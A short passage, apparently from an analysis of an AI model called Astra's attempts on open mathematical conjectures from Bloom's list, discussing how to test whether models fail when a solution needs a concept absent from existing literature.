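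The broader version can still be tested if it predicts that models will fail when a solution needs a concept missing from the existing literature. Astra's failures on Bloom's list don't yet confirm this. About a dozen of the 63 conjectures it failed to resolve in Epoch AI's attempts had solutions by 29 October, and mathematicians can now check whether those solutions needed new concepts. If a model found a solution that needed one, that would count against the broader version too. Nobody knows what solving the remaining conjectures requires. Astra's own solutions need the same check. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and mathematicians have yet to work out how much of it comes from the large body of earlier work on that problem.
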